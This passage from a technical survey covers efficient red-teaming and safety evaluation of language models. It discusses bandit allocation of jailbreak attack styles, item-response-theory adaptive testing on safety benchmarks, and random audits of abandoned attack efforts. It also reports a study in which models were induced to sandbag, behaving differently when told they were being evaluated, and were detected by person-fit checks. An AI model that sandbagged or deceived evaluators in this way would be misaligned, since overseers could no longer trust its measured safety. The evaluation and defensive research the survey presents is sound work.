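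However, those results come from counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which can greatly overstate how often attempts succeed. On a second benchmark, where a trained classifier judged the answers, epsilon-greedy led on five of six targets after ten attempts and on four of six after 20. The evidence that exploration helps within ten attempts is therefore weak.

An evaluator who wants to diagnose a model's weaknesses should test the styles equally, since a bandit may favor one simply because it had early luck. Ziakas and colleagues suggest using a bandit's choices for this diagnosis, but the two rules agreed on the most frequent style for only one of the four models they examined. On GPT-3.5, UCB used historical scenarios most often, while epsilon-greedy made 71% of its attempts in uncommon dialects.

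### One best attack or many failures

Successive halving and Hyperband are designed to find the single best option, and the bandit rules above to get as many successes as possible, but a red team usually wants many different failures. This mismatch matters most when each option is one attack on one request, because further calls reveal little once the attack has succeeded. It matters least when each option is an attack method, since a method that works can be tried on new requests.

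In a mixture of easy and hard efforts like the one described earlier, 13 of 64 efforts have a 50% chance of success on each call and 51 have a 1% chance. The evaluator has 768 calls, and the only signal is whether an effort has succeeded yet. Successive halving finds about 13 failures on average. By the fourth round, all eight remaining efforts have usually succeeded already, so the second half of the budget finds nothing new. Giving every effort an equal share finds about 19. Stopping each effort at its first success and sharing its remaining calls among the others finds about 20.

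Published scores can hide this problem. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested Thompson sampling on ordinary failures of an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They replayed 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios and weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for a failure involving an irreversible action. With 50 trials, their best version collected 86% of the highest possible score, compared with 25% for dividing the trials equally among scenarios. It used 3% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34% under equal division.

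But each repeated failure of the same scenario added to the score. Equal shares ran each of 50 scenarios once, so its roughly 22 failures were all in different scenarios. Thompson sampling's roughly 44 failures may have come from far fewer scenarios. Counting repeated failures is useful for measuring how unreliable an agent is on important tasks, but it doesn't show that Thompson sampling finds more kinds of failure. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury caution that finding more failures need not mean finding more diverse ones.

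An evaluator who wants an estimate for a whole benchmark needs another rule, one that allocates calls to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that Thompson sampling and a purely greedy rule both reduced uncertainty faster than round-robin on all but one dataset. The greedy rule was slightly more efficient, so extra exploration did not necessarily help.

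### Adapting the rules to a red team

The first change is to reward only new failures. Yao and colleagues did this by choosing one attack, removing the images it had broken, and searching again for the attack that worked best on the rest. Suppose attack A breaks 60 of 100 requests, B breaks 55, and C breaks 20. If A also breaks 50 of the requests that B breaks, but none that C breaks, the evaluator should run C after A, because C adds 20 failures and B adds only five.

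Thompson sampling needs a further correction because its Beta distribution assumes that an attack's success rate stays constant, but the rate of new failures falls as the attack exhausts a weakness. An attack that found 20 new failures in its first 20 attempts and none in the next ten would still have an estimated rate of 66%. The evaluator can fix this by giving older results less weight.

A milder preference for successful attacks also preserves variety. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested an aggressive and a subtle bandit over 10,000 trials and measured the number and diversity of successful attacks. Both bandits had much higher success rates than the baseline, but only the subtle one avoided unsuccessful combinations without obviously neglecting parts of the attack space.

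The second change reserves part of the budget for each category of harm. With ten categories, the planner can guarantee each one 5% of the calls and allocate the other half of the budget freely. Under successive halving, the evaluator can instead drop the worse half within each category. This also keeps a category that judges tend to score highly from crowding out the others. If some failures are much worse than others, the evaluator can multiply each attack's estimated success rate by a severity weight, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did. An irreversible failure with a 10% chance and a weight of 5 then has the same priority as a minor one with a 50% chance and a weight of 1.

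Third, the evaluator should compare efforts by expected new failures per unit of cost. An attack that finds a new failure in 40% of attempts at $2 each yields 0.2 new failures per dollar, while one that finds a new failure in 15% of attempts at $0.50 each yields 0.3. The price of the attacking model can matter as much as the number of target calls. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model, and in one case the cheap model was the right choice even though the expensive model's results improved faster with each additional query.

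Ranking by cost favours cheap attacks, but some failures may appear only in long, expensive conversations. The evaluator should reserve some calls for those conversations and for auditing samples of the efforts that the rule would stop. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a few trials are not enough to show that a scenario is safe.

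## Adaptive testing: choosing the next test item from the answers so far

The last section covered how to choose which attack to run next. The evaluator also has to choose which requests to send. A safety benchmark contains hundreds or thousands of test items, mostly harmful requests, and many reveal little because nearly every model refuses them or nearly every model complies. An adaptive test uses the target's answers so far to choose the next item. These answers are the early signal, and they predict the score the target would get on the whole benchmark.

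Psychologists developed computerized adaptive testing for human exams in the 1970s. The Graduate Management Admission Test and the United States nursing licence exam both use it. After a medium question, a candidate gets a harder one if they answered correctly and an easier one if they didn't. Because candidates answer different questions, examiners can't just count correct answers. They need a scale that accounts for each question's difficulty.

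### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) provides that scale by placing test-takers and questions on the same line. In a safety test, the test-taker is a language model and the "correct" answer is the safe one, usually a refusal. The common two-parameter version gives the probability P that a model answers an item safely:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The model's ability, θ, here means its tendency to answer safely. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering safely. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability around b. If b is 0 and a is 2, a model with an ability of −1 answers safely 12% of the time and one with an ability of 1 does so 88% of the time. If a is 1, the figures are 27% and 73%, so the item separates the two models less well.

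Before the adaptive test starts, researchers have to run many models on every item and estimate a and b from the results. During this step, called calibration, they usually set the scale so that the models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Which item to ask next

Fisher information measures how much one answer should narrow the estimate of θ. Let x be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The logarithm of the answer's probability is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P). Since P rises with θ at the rate aP(1 − P), the slope of this logarithm with respect to θ simplifies to a(x − P). The slope averages zero at the model's true ability, and its variance is the Fisher information:

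I = a²P(1 − P)

For a model with an estimated ability of 0, three items would compare as follows:

| Item | Chance of a safe answer | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| a = 2, b = 2 | 2% | 0.07 |

The best item discriminates sharply, and the model is as likely to pass it as to fail it. The item with b = 2 discriminates just as sharply, but the model will almost certainly fail it, so the answer adds little information. An item with b = −2 would add equally little because the model would almost certainly pass it.

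The test repeats four steps:

1. **Select** the unused item with the most information at the current estimate of θ, which starts at 0.
2. **Observe** the model's answer and have the judge mark it safe or unsafe.
3. **Update** the estimate using all the answers so far.
4. **Stop** if the estimate is precise enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise return to step 1.

For the update, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, find the θ that solves

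−θ + Σ a(x − P) = 0

and calculate its standard error as 1/√(1 + ΣI), with both sums running over the items asked so far. The −θ and the 1 come from the starting assumption that abilities follow a bell curve around 0.

If the model answers the first item in the table safely, its estimate rises from 0 to 0.52 and the standard error falls from 1 to 0.75. The information from the item with b = 2 then rises from 0.07 to 0.19, close to the 0.23 from the item with a = 1. One more safe answer would raise the estimate enough to make the harder item the more informative of the two.

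The number of items needed depends heavily on their discrimination, a. To reach a standard error of 0.3, the test needs 11 perfectly matched items with a = 2, or 41 with a = 1. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, stop the test when it reaches a precision target of this kind, but only after at least 30 items. They pick each item at random from the five most informative, so that the test doesn't overuse the same few.

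### Savings on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tested the method on six safety benchmarks in June 2026. For each benchmark, they held out ten models, calibrated the items on the remaining models, and ranked the ten by their estimated abilities. They compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark and averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a Spearman correlation of 0.90, and the correlation that the better of two random methods reached with the same number of items.

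| Benchmark | Total items | Items needed | Saving | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.74 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.75 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached | | |

These savings are relative to the full benchmark, and a random sample can save almost as much. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items gave a correlation of 0.93 and saved 99.3% of the calls, so choosing items adaptively saved at most 32 more calls per model. Calibration used about 410,000 responses, from 72 models on all 5,694 items, which Spagliardi and colleagues took from an existing public leaderboard. They recommend the method for benchmarks that evaluators will reuse on many models, and advise against it for a single evaluation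 or a short benchmark.

Adaptive choice helped least on HarmBench, where random items did just as well, and on SafetyBench. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test reached only 0.82 after 3,000 items, while a random sample reached 0.90 with about 556. One likely cause is that only 19 models were available to calibrate 11,435 items. With so few models, some items seem to discriminate well by luck, and the selection rule favours them, which is the same winner's curse that affects judge scores. The rule may also have chosen too narrow a range of difficulty, since a fixed subset with an even spread of difficulties reached 0.91 at 3,000 items.

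Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much luck affects estimates of how well an item discriminates between models. They split their models into two halves, calibrated the items on each half, and selected the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half. On the benchmark AdvBench, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the second half. Adding a statistical assumption that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

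Their August 2026 study is the larger of the two, covering 192 models, eight benchmarks and 5,255 items. They calibrated on three quarters of the models and predicted the full-benchmark scores of the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items were enough for a good estimate, which is 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks use. The error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items, and the model rankings correlated with the full-benchmark rankings at 0.92 to 0.94.

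The advantage over random items shrank quickly as the tests grew longer. It was 4% to 21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random choice was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score across all eight, 25 adaptive items were about as accurate as 55 random ones. Adaptive choice therefore roughly halved the number of calls compared with a random sample, which is useful but much less than a 97% to 99% reduction.

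The studies disagree about whether adaptive testing helps on HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear benefit at ten items, while Spagliardi and colleagues found none. They used different sets of models and items, and one measured the error in the score while the other measured the ranking. An evaluator should therefore compare an adaptive test with a random one on past results before relying on the adaptive test.

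### Safety is more than one ability

The two-parameter formula gives each model a single ability, but a model can be safe in one respect and unsafe in another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller set of factors that could explain the differences between models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

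Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so testing one would barely help predict the other. The evidence that contextual harm is a separate factor is weaker. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the existence of at least two firmly established. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm are also the only ones in the study that score answers by matching strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

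Some benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. HarmBench gives credit for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other (a correlation of about −0.7), so the scores partly cancelled out when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight benchmarks. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the rank correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger improvement than they got from any method of choosing items they tried.

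An adaptive red-teaming test that mixes requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm may estimate the model's average ability precisely without revealing that the model is weak on fraud. The evaluator can run a separate short test for each category, but each category then needs enough items and calibration data.

### Checking whether the answers fit

A calibrated set of items can also show that a model's answers are suspicious. A safe model should pass the easy items and fail mainly the hard ones. If it complies with requests that almost every model refuses, but refuses requests that most models answer, its overall score may look normal although the pattern is improbable. Person-fit statistics measure this. The one in the August study, l_z, starts from the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together:

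l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / (standard deviation of l)

Suppose a model should pass each of five easy items 90% of the time and each of five hard items 10% of the time. If it passes all the easy items and fails all the hard ones, l_z is 1.1. If it fails two easy items and passes two hard ones, it still scores five out of ten, but l_z is −3.2.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during an evaluation. They induced it by telling models in their instructions that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models did this on every item, some only in the category of harm where they were weakest, and others only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the l_z cut-off to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

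The check caught 90% of the runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks safer rather than inconsistent. A second check, which compared the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each type.

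The comparison needs an honest earlier result, so it can't expose a model that has been equally cautious in every test so far. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested only simple types of sandbagging, with about 30 runs each, and didn't test a model trained to avoid detection. If only one model in 100 were sandbagging, about 92% of the alerts would be false, even if the method detected 90% of sandbagging models. A poor fit is therefore a reason to test a model further, not proof that it is sandbagging.

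Adaptive testing weakens the person-fit check because it favours items with a P near 50%, for which safe and unsafe answers are about equally likely. If every item had a P of exactly 50%, l would be the same whatever the model answered. The August study ran its person-fit check on a fixed set of 196 HarmBench items and got nearly the same results on a subset of 100. An evaluator who wants both a short test and a person-fit check should add some very easy and very hard items to the adaptive ones.

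Stored answers can also help show whether a provider has changed the model it offers under the same name, which would make past results out of date. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers again from 16 services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models by comparing individual answers. One service disagreed with its own answers from two months earlier on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items. They conclude that its behaviour had changed, because resampling suggested that the normal rate of disagreement was 2.0%. But repeated runs under the same judge typically disagreed on 25% of items, so the evidence for a change is less clear than the 2.0% rate suggests.

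### When the new model is unlike the old ones

Calibration is based on earlier models' responses, and different items may be hard for a new model. To test how much this matters, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from 50 items, on 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the calibration models, two methods based on IRT missed the true score by an average of 3.5 and 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the plain average of a random sample.

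The researchers then calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the best 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a stronger model. The IRT errors rose to 5.1 and 4.7 points, while the random sample's error was 4.6. Even in the easier test, an evaluator could have matched the better IRT method by doubling the random sample to 100 items. These methods used the same subset for every model, so the results don't directly measure adaptive choice, but adaptive tests depend on the same kind of calibration.

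Li, Tang and colleagues found a milder decline. They calibrated an adaptive test of science questions on models released before May 2024 and used it on 322 later ones. The average error in the ability estimates was 0.13 to 0.16, depending on the stopping rule, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 when they split the models at random. The decline may have been milder because the later models were not necessarily stronger than all the earlier ones.

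Results from the new model can make up for some of the difference. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models with a method trained only on earlier releases. With one known score for the new model, the median error on its other benchmarks was 9.2 points. It fell to 4.8 with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. A few results from the new model improved the predictions more than adding more old models. But each known score requires running a whole benchmark, and even an error of 2.6 points is too large for an evaluator who needs to know whether a model fails on 0.1% or 1% of harmful requests.

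### The most informative item and the likeliest failure

The items that calibration removes are a more serious problem for red-teaming. If every calibration model passes an item, the item can't help rank them, and the formula can't give it a finite difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 items because no model answered them or all models got the same result. Li, Tang and colleagues dropped every item that more than 95% of models passed. They had over 3,000 models, so they could have dropped an item that more than 100 of them failed.

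Removing these items makes sense for estimating a score, but a new model may fail them. If 192 models all pass an item, a similar model's chance of failing it could still be as high as 1.5%, so 100 such items could be expected to reveal one or two failures. A model trained differently might fail more often. The three Anthropic models discussed earlier failed on largely different requests, so results from two of them would not have predicted the third's failures well.

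Even items that survive calibration may never appear in the test. The table compares three items for a fairly safe model with an ability of 2:

| Item | Chance of an unsafe answer | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| a = 1, b = 4 | 88% | 0.10 |
| a = 2, b = −1 | 0.25% | 0.01 |

An evaluator who wants to measure the model's ability should use the item with b = 2. One who wants a failure to show the developers should use the item with b = 4, although its result is easy to predict. Neither would choose the item with b = −1, but if that item asks for help with a biological weapon, an unsafe answer could matter more than any number of failures on the other two.

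An adaptive test also has few informative items to choose from when a model is very safe. If a model passes an item with a = 2 in 99.9% of cases, the item's information is 0.004, so 250 such items provide as much information as one well-matched item. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models in Spagliardi and colleagues' study answered more than 95% of the items safely. Evaluators of such models need harder items, which for a red team means stronger attacks, and they have to calibrate each new item on many models before using it in the test.

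*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a model will do on each question from other models' results or from the similarity between questions. To estimate an average score, it selects the question that should most reduce the uncertainty in the average. To find failures, it considers only questions that the model will probably get wrong and selects the one with the least certain prediction, which helps vary the kinds of question tried.

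In tests with a budget of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered 48% of the questions that the failure-finding rule chose from a yes-or-no reasoning benchmark, compared with 17.3% of random questions. On school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. But the failures were more alike, scoring about 0.7 on a measure of variety on which random questions scored 1.0. They were also wrong answers rather than harmful ones, so the size of the gain may not carry over to safety testing. Because the rule selects questions the model is likely to get wrong, the random sample's 17.3% is a better estimate of the overall failure rate on the reasoning benchmark than the 48%.

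The most informative items are suited to comparing versions of a model during training or checking whether an update has made it less safe. If the evaluator only needs to rank the models, the plain requests described earlier may use even fewer resources, as long as some of them succeed. An evaluator looking for failures to fix should choose the items most likely to expose them and reserve some calls for each category of harm, as in the last section. To look for a severe failure that no earlier model has shown, the evaluator should put the discarded items back and test a random selection of them.

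## Checking what was abandoned: rare failures and random audits

The last section recommended testing a random sample of the items that calibration discards. Stopped efforts need a similar check, because without their outcomes even a poor signal appears to miss no failures.

### How triage hides failures

Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the medical version, verification bias, in which doctors give the definitive test to only some patients and so misjudge how accurate their diagnoses are.

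When evaluators use an early signal to decide which red-teaming efforts to continue, they can see when a continued effort finds nothing, but not when an abandoned one would have found a failure.

Retraining the signal on the efforts that ran, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive solution, can make this worse. Suppose ten attack families each succeed on 10% of requests, and the evaluator tries each family on 20 requests and drops any that never succeeds. Each family has about a 12% chance of failing all 20 times, so the evaluator will probably drop at least one of the ten. A dropped family's record stays at zero because nobody tries it again. A family that was lucky at first stays in use, and its record falls towards 10% as results come in. New results therefore correct overestimates but not underestimates, and each round of retraining uses data from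 a narrower set of attacks.

Collecting more data doesn't correct a biased sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this with conversations in which users had graded every reply. They drew samples in which replies users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The error in average satisfaction persisted as the samples grew, and the true average fell outside the 95% confidence intervals far more than 5% of the time. Kawano and colleagues stress that nobody can detect or correct such a bias from the selected data alone.

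### Evidence that pruning removes failures

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, built a search tool that looks through a model's possible replies to a request for a harmful one. The tool ignores replies below a chosen likelihood, which the researchers set relative to the typical likelihood of a reply of the same length. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with 128 harmful requests and a limit of ten minutes each:

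| Least likely reply the search considers | Requests with a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| As likely as a typical reply | 16 (12.5%) |
| 1/10,000 as likely | 31 (24.2%) |
| 1/100,000,000 as likely | 40 (31.25%) |

With the strictest cut-off, the search missed at least 24 of the 40 requests known to be vulnerable. This pruning differs from stopping an effort after a poor judge score, and the least likely replies may never appear in ordinary use. But the result shows that a cut-off that seems reasonable can miss many failures just beyond it.

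Searches that found nothing were also seldom conclusive. With the middle cut-off, the tool found no harmful reply for 97 requests, but it ran out of time on 89 of them and finished the search for only eight. Even for those eight, a harmful reply could exist below the cut-off.

Guidance still helped find failures. Random sampling that processed as many tokens found harmful replies to only 11.7% of the requests, about half as many as the guided search. Lin and colleagues also gave low priority to replies that began with a refusal but did not discard them, because models sometimes refuse and then comply.

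Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found an even larger effect from repetition alone. They sent 313 harmful requests to the same model without any attack. When the model gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% got at least one harmful reply.

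Some of that increase could be judge error, because false alarms accumulate over repeated calls. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests on another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about one in 50,000.

### Guided search with valid estimates

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) that an evaluator can concentrate on likely failures and still estimate how often failures occur. They tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. The typical humanoid agent fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train a predictor of its failures, so they trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often during training.

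To search for a failure, they drew many random starting conditions and ran the one the predictor rated most dangerous. Random testing needed 198 times as many episodes to find a failure for driving and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid. They also tried replaying the situations in which earlier versions had failed. This was often efficient, but it never found a failure for one humanoid agent, because that agent had learned to handle those particular situations.

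To estimate the failure rate, the researchers sampled starting conditions with probability proportional to the square root of the predicted chance of failure. A starting condition with a predicted chance of 1% was therefore ten times as likely to be selected as one with 0.01%. They then weighted each failure by the inverse of its chance of selection. A poor predictor makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that every starting condition that could cause a failure has some chance of selection.

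The savings were smaller for estimation than for search. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 14 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to cover every common way of failing. If the predictor misses one, the estimate will usually be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

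Several studies from 2026 apply the same idea to language models. Angell and colleagues sampled replies from a copy of the model altered to make misbehaviour more likely, then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, but those events were particular tokens appearing in the output, which are much easier to define than harmful behaviour.

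Yang and colleagues warn of under-coverage, which occurs when the altered copy rarely produces some of the failures that matter. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in 100,000. The copy produces the first kind 10% of the time and the second one time in a million. The estimates average to the true rate over all runs, but in 999 of every 1,000 runs of 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining run, it appears once, with a weight of ten, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, or 500 times the true rate.

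*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to triage. It generates many replies at once and, at checkpoints, groups the partial replies by a signal and gives each group an equal share of the budget. Suppose 100 partial replies each carry a weight of 0.01, and five look promising. The method continues 50 copies drawn from those five, with a weight of 0.001 each, and 50 drawn from the other 95, with a weight of 0.019 each. If ten promising copies and none of the others become harmful, the estimated probability is 10 × 0.001, or 1%. A harmful reply from the unpromising group would count 19 times as much as one from the promising group.

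This estimate is unbiased whatever the signal, but a poor signal makes it nearly useless. In one test, the true probability of a toxic story was about one in 80,000. With random groups, the estimate was zero in 91.2% of runs, whereas ordinary sampling with the same number of samples would give zero in about 84%. Grouping by a toxicity score of the unfinished story was also less efficient than ordinary sampling. The best version used the model's internal state at first and the toxicity score later, and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Its estimates still varied between runs by more than the probability itself.

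An estimate of zero is weak evidence of safety. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that the best estimator depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. In their tests on small models, a method that tended to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily.

### A random audit

An audit sample is a random selection of the efforts that triage would stop, which the evaluator runs to the full budget anyway. An outsider testing a closed model can always run this kind of audit, even without access to the model's probabilities or internal state, which some other methods require.

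Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 efforts, continues the 200 with the best signals, and finds 40 failures. The evaluator also finishes a random 80 of the 800 stopped efforts and finds two more. Because this audit covered a tenth of the stopped efforts, the estimate for all 800 is about 20 failures.

| | Efforts | Efforts run | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
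| Good signal | 200 | 200 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Poor signal | 800 | 80 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 42 | | 60 |

The estimated failure rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Dividing the 42 failures by the 280 efforts that ran would give 15%, which is far too high because most of those efforts had good signals. Without the audit, the evaluator might have reported 4% by assuming that none of the 800 stopped efforts would have found a failure.

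DAPRO, the method described earlier for multi-turn attacks, weights its results in the same way to avoid bias. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and the result is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

N is the number of efforts started, yᵢ is 1 if effort i found a failure and 0 if not, and πᵢ is its chance of being run to the end. The sum covers only the efforts that were run to the end.

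Based on the audit, triage found 40 of an estimated 60 failures, a recall of 67%. This estimate is very uncertain because the 80 audits found only two failures. The 95% confidence interval for the number of failures among the 800 stopped efforts is 3 to 67, which corresponds to an overall failure rate of 4.3% to 10.7% and a recall of 37% to 93%.

The signal can reduce this uncertainty if it gives each effort a predicted chance of failure. Kawano and colleagues describe a method that adds up the predictions for all efforts and uses the audit to correct the total. Suppose the predictions add up to 24 failures among the 800 stopped efforts and three among the 80 audited ones. An average group of 80 would have a predicted total of 2.4, so the audited efforts had a higher predicted risk than average. The audit found two failures, one fewer than predicted. Because it covered a tenth of the stopped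 efforts, the method multiplies that difference by ten and estimates 24 − 10 = 14 failures, instead of the 20 estimated from the audit alone. With a random audit, this method has little bias even if the predictions are poor, but it is more precise only if they are good.

Audits also keep the signal from becoming narrower. If the evaluator in the earlier example had audited one in ten of the efforts it skipped, the unlucky attack family would have got ten more tries for every 100 requests. There is a 65% chance that at least one of those ten would succeed, which would show that the family works.

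People can correct for a judge's errors in much the same way by auditing a random sample of its verdicts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) tested this on partly simulated data for four AI agents. Correcting every agent's score with a single judge error rate left a bias of up to 0.245 and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Weighted random audits kept the bias below 0.003.

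### What a clean audit leaves open

Suppose the evaluator stops 10,000 efforts, audits 300 of them at random and finds no failures. If a share p of the stopped efforts would have found a failure, the chance that the audit finds none is about (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. About 100 of the other 9,700 efforts could therefore still have found failures if they had continued.

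This bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of audits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this rule of three to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety testing. Reducing the chance of finding no failures to 5% takes 299 trials if the true failure rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%.

For severe harms, the evaluator may care about even a single failure among the 10,000 stopped efforts. The table shows how many audits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The last column assumes that each stopped effort had 90 calls left, as in the first section's example.

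| Failures among 10,000 stopped efforts | Audits needed | Calls to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 295 | 27,000 |
| 10 | About 2,590 | 233,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 855,000 |

Finding a single hidden failure therefore takes almost as many calls as skipping triage. An audit of 300 would find it only 3% of the time.

Finding no failures in the 300 audits also provides little information about each category of harm. If the audits are spread evenly over ten categories, each gets 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate in any one category is 9.5%.

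The bound gets weaker if the audited efforts resemble one another. If they come in groups of m similar efforts, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 audits count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 1.9%. Kaur notes that this correction is only approximate when used for a bound. The bound also rises if the judge misses real failures. If it recognises only three quarters of them, the bound for 300 independent audits goes from 1% to 1.3%.

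In an attack that adapts to the target's replies, each probe depends on the ones before it, so Kaur counts an adaptive campaign of 100 probes as one trial. Auditing 300 such campaigns gives 300 trials, not 30,000, and the bound applies only to attacks of the same kind and length.

A few stronger tests can be more informative than many weak ones. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the odds would fall by only a third, because success would have been likely either way. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a red team has to run its campaign on a model known to have the weakness, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a result.

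### Audits in law and software testing

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to hand over relevant documents from a collection too large to read. Software ranks the documents, people review the highest-ranked ones, and the rest go unread. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes the usual check, called an elusion test. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents that nobody planned to review or hand over, and the share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

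A federal judge in Illinois also applied elusion testing to an ordinary keyword search in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018).

A low elusion rate can be misleading. In the red-teaming example it is 2 in 80, or 2.5%, yet triage missed a third of all failures. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for review software, recommends sampling from all documents, including those already reviewed, so that the test also measures recall and the overall share of relevant documents. A red team that runs every high-signal effort already knows what those efforts found, so it only needs to audit the abandoned ones.

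ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that legal reviewers may be biased by knowing that every document in the sample was originally judged irrelevant. Red teams can avoid this bias by mixing audited efforts with continued ones and not telling the judge which are which.

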